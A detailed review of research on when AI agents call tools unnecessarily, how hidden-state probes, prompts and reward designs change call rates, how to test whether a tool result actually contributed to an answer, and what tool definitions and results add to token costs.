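Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, and a tool call costs 0.02 points and raises the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 96%. The call is not worth making, because it adds only 0.01 points on average. An agent might still make it because it wrongly puts its unaided chance at 80%, or because it judges its chances perfectly but gives cost no weight. Call rates cannot distinguish these two causes.

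### A signal inside the model

Sun and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of whether it needed a tool. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the model uses to compute the next piece of text. The team recorded the hidden states at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They labelled a question as needing a tool if the model failed it without one.

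They then trained a linear probe on 900 of these questions to estimate the probability that a question needs a tool. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training the probe does not change the model.

The team measured the probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a random question that needs a tool than to a random question that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions that need a tool, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that do not, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

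On 2,250 new tasks, the probes predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states encode when a tool is needed, but the models fail to act on this information. If so, Zeng and colleagues are wrong to attribute unnecessary calls to models' inaccurate estimates of their own knowledge.

### Need or surface difficulty?

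A probe that detected only long numbers and unfamiliar names would achieve a high AUROC on When2Tool, even if the model had no self-knowledge. The easy arithmetic problems use short numbers, while the hard ones use numbers in the trillions. The easy knowledge questions are about famous facts, and the hard ones are about invented people and events that no model could know.

The probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91 on medium-difficulty tasks alone, so they detect more than the three difficulty levels. But each level covers 15 kinds of task, and a probe could learn that a model is worse at, say, determinants than at dates.

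Sun and colleagues compared their probe for tool need with a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. They used each probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should call a tool. At nearly the same number of calls, about 0.46 per task, the model scored 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe, so difficulty alone gave most of the benefit. The need probe also had more training examples, including some of medium difficulty. Sun and colleagues say the test does not rule out surface cues.

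The signal is weaker when the question's wording contains fewer clues. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B scored only 0.67 to 0.80, and probes trained on the questions scored 0.64 to 0.84. Predicting one model's failures from another model's hidden states would be a more direct check. If this worked equally well, the probe would be detecting properties of the question rather than the model's assessment of itself.

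### Knowing and doing

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared when four small models needed a tool with when they called one. Each model got 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. The study counted a model as needing the tool on a task if it failed at least one of ten runs without it. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model called the tool, calculated from the paper's counts.

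| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, tool not needed | TruthfulQA, tool needed | TruthfulQA, tool not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Most of the models called tools more often when they needed them, but the difference was small. The smallest model called the calculator more often on problems it could solve without it than on problems it could not. Missed calls were as much of a problem as unnecessary ones. Three of the four models skipped at least 70% of the calls they needed on arithmetic.

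The models' decisions about calling the tool did not match their need for it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, never calling the tool would have produced fewer mismatches. The strict definition of need inflates some of these figures, because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

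Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on 98% of Soni's control tasks but on only 14% of the problems it could solve in Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic tests. The two studies used different tasks and different software to present the tools. Cheng and colleagues wrote a separate interface for each model's own call format, and a standard template was already suspected of making Llama models call tools nearly every time. Soni attributes the high rate to the Llama 3.1 family and its training, but the interface may be partly responsible.

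Like Sun and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues could predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool, at least for arithmetic. They trained a second probe to predict whether the model would call the tool. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the two directions were nearly at right angles just before the model began to write. A stronger sign of need would therefore do little to make a call more likely. They call this a knowing-doing gap and conclude that most mistaken decisions arise when the model turns its assessment of need into action.

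The evidence for a gap is suggestive, but it has two weaknesses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors in the weights also push two directions towards a right angle, and TruthfulQA supplies few examples for estimating them. The comparison also favours the probe, because Cheng and colleagues trained it on the correct labels, so we would expect it to match need better than the model's own decisions did. The model may not use the signal that the probe extracts.

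### Prompts that also cut needed calls

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to make fewer calls. Sun and colleagues tried several such instructions, with and without asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool. The table shows the average change across the six models, relative to a prompt that says nothing about when to use tools. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

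| Remedy | Accuracy, all tasks | Calls per task, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks | Calls per task, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 | −0.06 | −1.9 | −0.04 |
| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | −8.4 | −0.46 | −11.1 | −0.35 |
| Use sparingly, and reason first | −19.7 | −1.00 | −29.3 | −0.84 |
| Probe&Prefill | −1.7 | −0.48 | −0.8 | −0.24 |

Asking models to call tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive cut calls substantially, but it also cut calls on hard tasks, where models need them. Asking them to reason first increased the average loss, mainly because it broke tool use in the Llama models, which described calls but never wrote a valid one. Adding reasoning to the neutral prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%.

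Sun and colleagues' method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe indicates that the task probably needs no tool, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins by saying that the model needs a tool. The model writes the rest of the reply and can still depart from that opening. On average, the method reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond per task.

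Results varied widely around that average. Qwen3-4B made 38% fewer calls and lost 0.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B made 36% fewer calls, and its score fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B gained about 5 points. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states and control over the start of its reply, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

On the factual questions, Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy, but it is less clear that the probe was responsible. On the set with the largest reduction, the model made 670 searches for 250 questions under the neutral prompt and 297 with Probe&Prefill. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory reduced searches almost as much, to 312. Accuracy was 36.0% with that instruction and 39.2% with Probe&Prefill, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the reduction may have come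 from stopping repeated searches on the same question.

Cheng and colleagues also used their probe to force a tool call when it predicted that the model needed one and to block calls otherwise. For Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. These figures measure whether decisions matched need, so they don't show how many more answers were correct.

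### A reward that ignores calls

Training may explain why a model that can tell when it needs a tool does not act on it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and receives a reward for each attempt. The software then calculates a training signal for each attempt, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

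A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In this invented example, a model attempts a problem four times. The first two number columns use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The last two also subtract 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, as Zeng and colleagues did in one experiment.

| Attempt | Reward for the answer only | Advantage | Reward with a penalty for calls | Advantage |
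|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +0.69 |
| Correct, 1 call | 1 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.63 |
| Correct, 5 calls | 1 | +0.58 | 0.75 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, 2 calls | −1 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.72 |

When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a correct attempt with five tool calls earns as much as one with none. If the model makes four attempts at a problem and all are correct, their rewards are equal and it learns nothing from them. A model that learned to call tools on hard problems may therefore keep calling them on easy ones.

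Rewarding correct answers explains harmless extra calls better than harmful ones. A call that turns a correct answer into a wrong one lowers the reward, so training should discourage such calls where they happen often enough. This kind of reward also doesn't always produce frequent calls. ZeroTIR-7B, which also learned to use an interpreter this way, averaged 0.21 calls on easy GSM8K problems, compared with 3.09 for ReTool-32B.

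Zeng and colleagues counted tool calls while training Qwen2.5 models that were rewarded only for their answers. On AIME competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. Its score with the interpreter on the 2024 problems also rose, from 10% to 40%, so many of the extra calls may have been useful.

### Rewards that count calls

Training with the penalty of 0.05 per call gives better evidence that some of those calls were unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues continued training with the penalty and compared the results with those of the answer-only reward on GSM8K and two years of AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer calls, and its average score fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model made 60.7% fewer, and its average rose by less than a point. The evidence was clearest on GSM8K, where the smaller model cut its calls from 2.2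 per problem to 0.3 and still scored about 92%. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, but that could be chance because the test has only 30 problems.

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a simple penalty cannot work well, because a large one discourages needed calls and a small one is negligible compared with the difference between right and wrong answers. In the example, the advantages of the attempts with no calls and one call differ by only 0.06 with the penalty, while those of a right and a wrong answer differ by more than 2.

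But the argument applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the number of calls. The standard deviation then shrinks along with the penalty, so even a tiny penalty has its full effect, unless the training method discards such groups. The large reductions that Zeng and colleagues achieved also show that a small penalty can work.

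Yan and colleagues trained Metis, an Alibaba agent that answers questions about images using code and search, with two separate signals. The first compares all attempts by accuracy. The second compares only the correct attempts and rewards each with 1/(T + 1), where T is its number of tool calls. In the invented example, the three correct attempts would receive 1, 0.5 and 0.17, which become advantages of +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. Because the second signal excludes wrong answers, it doesn't reward giving up quickly. The training software gives it a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for accuracy.

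Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with ordinary training to 2% with the two signals. Accuracy rose slightly, for instance from 88.7% to 91.1% on V*, which tests finding small details in large images. Tools used this rarely can have changed few answers, so most of any improvement must come from better answers without them.

Raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered scores on all five tests in the comparison, and the V* score dropped to 87.4%, below that of ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the model had become too reluctant to use tools on difficult tasks. However, the differences are only a few points, and a weight of 0.10 also gave a lower V* score than no weight. The researchers reported their final results on the same tests they used to compare the weights, so the advantage of 0.15 may be partly luck.

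### Learning from examples

Models can also learn to make unnecessary calls from the examples they are trained to imitate. Yan and colleagues point out that many existing examples come from weaker models, which needed tools for simple questions that a stronger model can answer without them. To avoid this problem, the team discarded every example that their starting model solved without tools in all eight attempts.

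Qian and colleagues wrote training examples that explain why a step does or doesn't need a tool. They split each question into steps, used GPT-4o to mark whether each step needed a tool, and added a reason for each mark. Models trained on these examples used tools 24% less, and their performance improved by 37%.

Training a model on examples of when to call a tool does not always reduce its calls. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate direct answers for tasks it could solve alone and transcripts with tool calls for the rest. After 900 examples, its accuracy had risen from 89.2% to 91.3%, but its calls per task had barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.95. After 6,000 examples, it made 1.00 calls per task.

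Zeng and colleagues had more success with preference training, which trains a model to favour one of two responses to the same problem. They paired responses that used at most one call with responses that used many. ReTool-32B then made 82.8% fewer calls, but Qwen3-8B made only 22.7% fewer.

Training raised ReTool-32B's GSM8K score with the interpreter from 87.3% to 94.2%. The model had scored about 94.9% without the interpreter, so the training removed nearly all of the loss but did not make the tool useful on these problems. It is unclear whether scores fall on harder problems. Qwen3-8B fell from 43% to 33% on AIME 2024 but rose from 27% to 33% on AIME 2025, and each test has only 30 problems.

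### When a request fits the tool's arguments

Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch prices. The request supplies both inputs the tool needs, a game title and a region. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* tests whether this match leads models to call the tool, a tendency the paper calls structural alignment bias.

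The call in this example is useless, but it isn't unnecessary in the sense used so far, because the model can't look up the price by itself either. The model should respond that it lacks the right tool. On the standard test of irrelevant tools, Zeng and colleagues found that leading models made a call in about 20% of cases and open models in 37.5%.

Models try to call an irrelevant tool far more often when its arguments fit the request. The Spider-Man example comes from a study that tested five open models on 5,050 mismatched pairs of this kind. The models tried to make a call in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.16% when each request came with a random tool instead. With up to four more matching arguments, the rate rose as high as 90.4%.

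The comparison with a random tool doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments, because the tool's subject also differs from the request's. To isolate it better, the researchers kept the request and the tool's name but replaced one argument, for example swapping the region for an option to include extra game content. The rate of wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B, a Llama model specially trained for tool use. The remaining errors may come from the shared subject or from the arguments that still fitted the request.

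The same bias might cause unnecessary calls. The question "What is 235 × 48?" contains all the inputs a calculator needs, whether or not the model can do the multiplication itself. The experiment included no tasks like this, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

Telling the models to refuse when no tool was suitable lowered the average rate of wrong calls from 56% to 45%. Changing the models' attention weights, which control how strongly one part of the text influences another, worked better. The researchers strengthened the weights that helped the models compare the tool's purpose with the request and weakened those that helped them match arguments. This lowered the rate to 11%, even for tools that were not used to choose the weights.

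On a separate test of ordinary tool use, most models' scores changed by no more than 2 points. Qwen3-8B lost 4 points on tasks that needed one call and gained 4 on tasks that needed several calls at once. Like Probe&Prefill, this method requires access to the model's internals.

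## How can one tell whether a call contributed to the answer?

A correct answer after a tool call does not show that the call helped, because the model might have answered correctly without it. In an example from *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, an agent has to say what material a glove in a photo is made of. It writes and runs a short program, then answers correctly. But the program only displays the photo again, and a model without tools also gets the answer right.

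The simplest check is to run the same task without the tool and compare the two results. The agent may be right both times, wrong both times, right only with the tool (a repair) or right only without it (an induced error). If an agent calls the tool only when it needs to, the tasks where it makes a call should include many repairs and few that it gets right both times.

### Two agents with and without tools

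The researchers applied this check to two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on 15 benchmarks covering photos, text in images, charts and mathematics. Both agents write code that can crop an image or do a calculation. The researchers compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbade code, and with a text-only model they trained on part of DeepEyesV2's training data, rewritten to remove the tool calls.

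The table gives percentages of the tasks on which the agent called a tool.

| Agent | Reference | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Repairs | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | Same agent, no tools | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Text-only model | 52.0 | 28.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Thyme | Same agent, no tools | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Thyme | Text-only model | 67.9 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

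The calls introduce about as many errors as they fix. The team concludes that these agents have learned to make calls more reliably than they have learned to benefit from them.

But the totals combine opposite effects on different tests. Compared with its run without tools, DeepEyesV2 had about 220 repairs and 95 induced errors on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, it had about 13 repairs and 65 induced errors. Thyme had 27 repairs and 4 induced errors on the mathematics problems where it called a tool, but 9 repairs and 27 induced errors on photos and text. Splits this uneven are unlikely to be due to chance.

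### Tasks that the agent also solves without tools

Of the tasks that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two references. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Like the capability overlap in the calculator experiment, these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that tools added almost nothing.

With two references, each success has two chances of being matched. If a model solves a task 70% of the time, at least one of two reruns will solve it 91% of the time. In the benchmark-level counts, DeepEyesV2's own run without tools solved only 85% of the tasks it had solved with them, and Thyme's solved 91%. Conversely, DeepEyesV2 with tools solved about 85% of the tasks it had solved without them. Two runs of the same agent under identical conditions might overlap by about as much.

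Thyme's figure is also weak evidence about calls, because Thyme rarely made any. It called a tool on only 804 of about 28,000 tasks, while DeepEyesV2 called one on nearly every task. Thyme solved 16,934 tasks with tools available, but called one on only about 610 of them.

It therefore helps to count repairs and induced errors separately for runs with and without a call. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, at many points during the training of two models that can enlarge parts of an image. They found that training mainly improved the models' answers without the tool and reduced the harm from having it, but did little to help the models use it to correct their mistakes.

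For Thyme, the published counts imply about 1,460 repairs relative to its run without tools. Only 36 of them came in runs where Thyme made a call. The repair rate was 4.5% in those runs and about 5.2% in runs without a call, where no tool result could have contributed.

Some of the repairs without a call probably come from the prompt that forbids code. Thyme's score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, fell from 47.3% to 41.6% under that prompt. Thyme had called a tool on only 48 of the 3,940 problems, so losing those calls can explain at most 1.2 points of the 5.7-point drop. The prompt itself therefore seems to have lowered the score, which makes the tools look more useful than they were. The few calls may still have helped, since the repair rate was 23% on those 48 problems and 6–7% on the others.

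### The extra runs that would settle it

When the researchers repeated their evaluations, scores varied by at most 1.3 points. This doesn't show how many individual answers changed by chance. To find that out, they would need to count the repairs and induced errors between two identical runs. They would then subtract these counts from the totals.

In robotics, *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) measures how often an intervention turns a failed attempt into a success and how often it turns a success into a failure, then subtracts the same rates for a plain rerun. This correction matters there because three runs from the same starting point gave inconsistent outcomes in 39% to 60% of cases.

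With tools, DeepEyesV2 solved 24% of the tasks it had failed without them (repairs) and failed 15% of those it had solved (induced errors). If a second run without tools would also solve 20% of the failed tasks and fail 12% of the solved ones, tool access would explain only 4 percentage points of the repair rate and 3 points of the induced error rate.

The overlap between runs with and without tools should also be compared with the overlap between two runs with tools. If a second run with tools solved only 85% of the tasks that the first had solved, an 85% overlap with a run without tools would not suggest that the tools mattered. Repeating each task several times in both conditions would be better still, because it could reveal tasks where tools raise the success rate from, say, 20% to 80%. These tasks may not show up in the overlap, since a single lucky run without tools counts as a match.

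### Keeping only the call or only the result

The team also edited finished runs. In one version, they kept the agent's call but replaced the tool's result with an empty placeholder. In the other, they kept the result and deleted the call. The agent then answered again from the edited text. The table shows how often the new answer had the same score, right or wrong, as the original.

| Tasks | DeepEyesV2, no tools | DeepEyesV2, call only | DeepEyesV2, result only | Thyme, no tools | Thyme, call only | Thyme, result only |
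|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 82.9% | 90.0% | 82.8% | 92.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Text in images | 90.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Charts | 83.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Mathematics | 76.8% | 82.9% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools, 87.1% with the tool results blanked and 83.3% without tools, so most of its advantage did not depend on the results. Writing the code may have helped the agent work through the question, or the prompt that forbade code may have lowered the score without tools.

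Deleting a call but keeping its results also removes any reasoning in the code. When DeepEyesV2 had only the results, its MathVerse score fell from 52.2% to 40.2%, below the 48.6% it reached without tools. The agent had lost the context that explained the results, so the drop doesn't show that they were useless.

Thyme shows the opposite pattern, with slightly closer agreement when the result remains. On mathematics, the 0.8-point difference between the edits is probably noise. Thyme called a tool on no more than 1.3% of the problems in any mathematics benchmark, yet over 10% of its scores changed after either edit, so most of the changes must have happened in runs with nothing to edit. This suggests that Thyme's mathematics answers flip by chance roughly 9% of the time. The difference on text in images is better evidence, because Thyme made calls on 36% of the OCRBench tasks.

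*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains another weakness of editing finished runs. An agent may describe an image that a tool returned and then make another call. If an experimenter blanks the image but keeps the description, the information is still in the description.

### Asking another model to judge

A judge model can read each run and label what the call did. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, the judge labelled a call a genuine contribution if its result was new and correct and the agent used it properly. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of the tasks that had this label and 61.7% of all tasks where it had made a call. For Thyme, the figures were 79.4% and 75.3%. The label therefore did little to identify tasks that the agent could solve only with a tool.

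The judge may still have described the runs correctly, because an agent can use a calculator's result in its answer even if it could have worked out the number itself. Reading the run can show that the agent used the result, but not whether it would have failed without it.

### Which tool deserves the credit?

An experimenter may also want to know which of an agent's several tools helped. Zhou and colleagues analysed about 123,000 runs and 224,000 calls by five models in OpenVLHarness, the harness that raised average scores by about 10 points or more. For each tool, they compared scores with and without the harness on the questions where a model had called that tool.

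The table gives the change in percentage points for two of the models. The figures for other questions, where the model did not use the tool, are calculated from its overall gain because some of the published figures are inconsistent with that gain. For example, Zhou and colleagues list a loss of 20.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions where it did not use the object finder. But the model gained 14.3 points on the 54% of questions where it did and 10.1 points overall, which implies a gain of about 5 points on the rest.

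| Tool | Qwen3-VL-8B, questions with a call | Qwen3-VL-8B, other questions | GPT-6 Astra, questions with a call | GPT-6 Astra, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | +20.9 | +9.2 | +26.1 | +4.6 |
| Object finder | +14.3 | +5.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 |
| Zoom | −1.6 | +10.9 | +9.4 | +5.3 |
| Coding assistant | +2.8 | +10.4 | +7.0 | +6.2 |

Zhou and colleagues warn that these figures are correlational, because the model chooses when to call each tool and may use other tools on the same question. Image search stands out for both models, but they used it on questions they did badly on without tools. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32% on those questions without the harness, compared with 50% on all questions, so it had more room to improve. The 1.6-point loss with zoom doesn't show that zooming did harm, because the model may have used zoom on questions it was already likely to get wrong. Removing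 one tool at a time would avoid this problem.

As a check, Zhou and colleagues looked at questions on which the model made no call. The average change on those questions was between −1.8 and +1.8 points for all five models, so the harness's extra instructions probably explain little of the overall gain. But this check also depends on the model's choices, because a model may skip the tools mostly when a run is going well.

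### Changing the result during the run

A stronger test lets the model decide when to call a tool and changes only what the tool returns. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt, available actions and procedure the same but varied whether the tool returned real results, no results or misleading ones. In the search tasks, the misleading results were paragraphs from the wrong pages.

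| Task | Model | Real results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA questions | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. Every score was 13 to 31 points higher with real results than with no results. Nothing else differed between the conditions, so this is good evidence that the results contributed to the answers.

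Even when a tool's results contribute to the answer, the agent may have done better without the tool. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.0% with a calculator, and the calculator's results accounted for 31 of those points. But Zeng and colleagues found that the same model scored 91.6% on GSM8K with no tool. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

The scores with misleading results measure only how much harm false information does. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results that 14 models received. On average, the models adopted 68.0% of the corrupted web search results. This shows that search results can change answers, but not that accurate results improve them.

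Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that enlarge parts of a photo. Whenever an agent asked for a close-up, the harness returned a random part of the same photo. The table gives results on V*, the test of finding small details in images.

| Agent | Calls per question | No tool | Real close-ups | Random close-ups | Random close-ups, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
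| Thyme | 0.1 | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |

DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2, made about one call per question and did just as well with random close-ups, so its calls seem to have contributed almost nothing on this test. Thyme's score barely changed either, but it made so few calls that even useless results could hardly have lowered it. With only 191 questions, differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

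Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B often noticed that a random image was wrong and kept asking for another until they reached the limit of 12 calls. Runs that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues made the agents answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered most of its loss, but its score of 73.0% was still below the 84.2% it reached without tools. The random images therefore did harm beyond removing useful information, and the 18-point gap between real and random close-ups is larger than the benefit of the real ones, which raised the agent's score by 7 points compared with having no tool.

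### The effect of a single result

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of individual results on multiple-choice questions. They stopped a run just after a call and read the probability that the model gave to each option. They then calculated the correct option's lead, which is its probability minus that of the most likely wrong option. They did this once with the real close-up and again with random ones, keeping the earlier text and the call the same:

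effect of the result = lead after the real close-up − lead after a random close-up

In DeepEyes, the correct option's lead rose by an average of 0.41 after a real close-up and 0.36 after a random one, so the image's content accounted for only 0.05. Calling the tool seems to have made the model more confident in the right answer, whatever the image showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead rose by 0.20 after a real close-up and by almost nothing after a random one. But the model made 64% of its calls when the correct option already led by more than 0.95, so the image could add little.

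This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also measures the model's preference right after the result, and later calls could change the final answer.

### Randomly blocking results

Randomly assigning an intervention can reveal its effect on the final answer without access to the model's internals. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which, each time an agent proposes a tool call, the harness randomly decides whether a reviewer checks the call first. The agent then continues as usual. Because this choice doesn't depend on how hard the task is or why the agent made the call, reviewed and unreviewed calls are comparable on average.

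The same design could test whether results contribute to answers. At each call, the harness would randomly return either the real result or a message that the tool is unavailable. No published study seems to have done this with ordinary tool results, though Sawarni and colleagues randomised reviews and, in a coding test, hostile feedback. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report scores for real, missing, misleading and random results, but they treated every call in a run the same way, so we can't tell from the scores which calls mattered. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only the first search result, which caused a large share of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B, but that test measures the harm done by a misleading result, not the value of a real one.

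In an invented example, an agent makes one search in each of 1,000 runs, and the harness blocks half of the searches at random. The agent succeeds in 70% of the runs with a search result and 64% of the runs without one. Receiving the search result therefore raises the success rate by 6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 12. The experimenter could also compare types of call, such as searches made before and after the agent has drafted an answer, but would need many more runs.

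Runs with several calls are harder to interpret. If the harness blocks one search, the agent may repeat it and find the same page, so the blocked result appears to have no effect even though the agent needed the information. Sawarni and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect of intervening once from that of following a rule throughout the run, such as blocking every search. Few runs in the random data follow such a rule; with five searches, the harness blocks all of them in only one run in 32. Estimating the rule's effect from the other runs requires extra assumptions about how the effects of interventions vary and combine.

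An average effect also can't show whether a particular call mattered in a particular run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to test individual steps in simulated environments that the software can restore exactly. The method returns the run to the chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue from there five times. As a control, it also lets the agent continue five times after repeating the original action, because the agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing has changed.

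To test a tool result in this way, an experimenter would keep the call and block only the result. With five continuations that include the result and five that don't, the experimenter could detect only very large effects. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 32 percentage points. For a margin of error of 20 points, testing a single call would take about 48 continuations with the result and 48 without it.

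## When is a tool worth its cost?

A tool call can help an agent reach the right answer and still cost more than the answer is worth. A developer deciding whether to offer a tool has to weigh the gain in score against the full cost the tool adds.

### What a tool adds to the bill

The model reads a tool's definition on every request, and it reads each result again on every later turn. Some tools also charge a fee per call, and the user has to wait for the calls to finish.

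Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, counted 78 tokens for a minimal MCP tool that only repeats its input, and 15,618 for a list of 200 such tools. Reading that list once costs about 5 cents at $3 per million input tokens, the price Varshney gives for Claude Sonnet 5. Real tools need more text; the 58 in Anthropic's example average about 950 tokens each.

Most model services keep no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole list again on each turn. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) calculates the total as the number of turns times the combined length of the definitions. For 120 tools of 395 tokens each over 30 turns, that is 1.42 million tokens, or $4.27 at the same price. This figure is calculated for a typical company's setup, not measured, and it assumes full price on every turn, though providers often charge less for text repeated between requests.

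Results accumulate in the same way. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, describe each request as the standing instructions plus the whole history plus the new message. If the instructions and definitions take S tokens and each turn adds another a tokens, then over N turns the model reads:

N × S + a × N(N + 1)/2 tokens

With S = 10,000 and a = 1,000, a run of 10 turns takes 155,000 input tokens and a run of 20 turns takes 410,000, about 2.6 times as many. Repeated failures therefore use a lot of tokens, and Ding and colleagues saw token counts grow rapidly when agents got stuck retrying failed calls.

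One study measured 820 tasks, such as finding nearby pizza shops or looking up an exchange rate, using a coding agent called Cline as the harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an average of 166,000 tokens and 71 seconds per task, and GPT-4o-mini used 90,000 tokens and 32 seconds. The published costs per request imply about 32 cents per task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1 cent for GPT-4o-mini. About 99% of the tokens were input, which includes Cline's own long instructions as well as the tool definitions and results.

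In *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) measured how these costs grow with question difficulty. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions about open-source software using four live data sources.

| Question | Time | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, one source | 8.9 s | 4,671 | $0.017 |
| One project, several sources | 30.3 s | 9,965 | $0.044 |
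| Several projects and sources | 51.8 s | 34,959 | $0.130 |

Input tokens make up about three quarters of the cost of the hardest questions, and Dobrovolskyi attributes most of the growth to tool results piling up in the context. Dividing the work among several agents, each with its own context, cut the cost of those questions to $0.079. On the middle group, dividing the work reduced the number of tokens but raised the cost to $0.052, because a larger share were output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens. The experiment had no condition without live data, so the table shows the full cost of answering with tools, not the extra cost of having them.

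Song and colleagues report that tools multiplied the number of input tokens by 3.25 to 236.5, depending on the model and type of task. The lowest figure seems slightly off, since the token counts behind it are 40,000 and 170,000, which imply a factor of about four.

These factors are large partly because the original prompts were short. Claude-4's token use rose from 0.04 million to 9.46 million on text-continuation tasks, a factor of 236.5, and from 0.70 million to 57.0 million on reasoning tasks, a factor of 81. At $3 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost about $169 for reasoning but only $28 for text continuation, despite its larger factor. Like the accuracy figures from the same test, the token counts cover only prompted calls, so they probably overstate the cost of optional tools.

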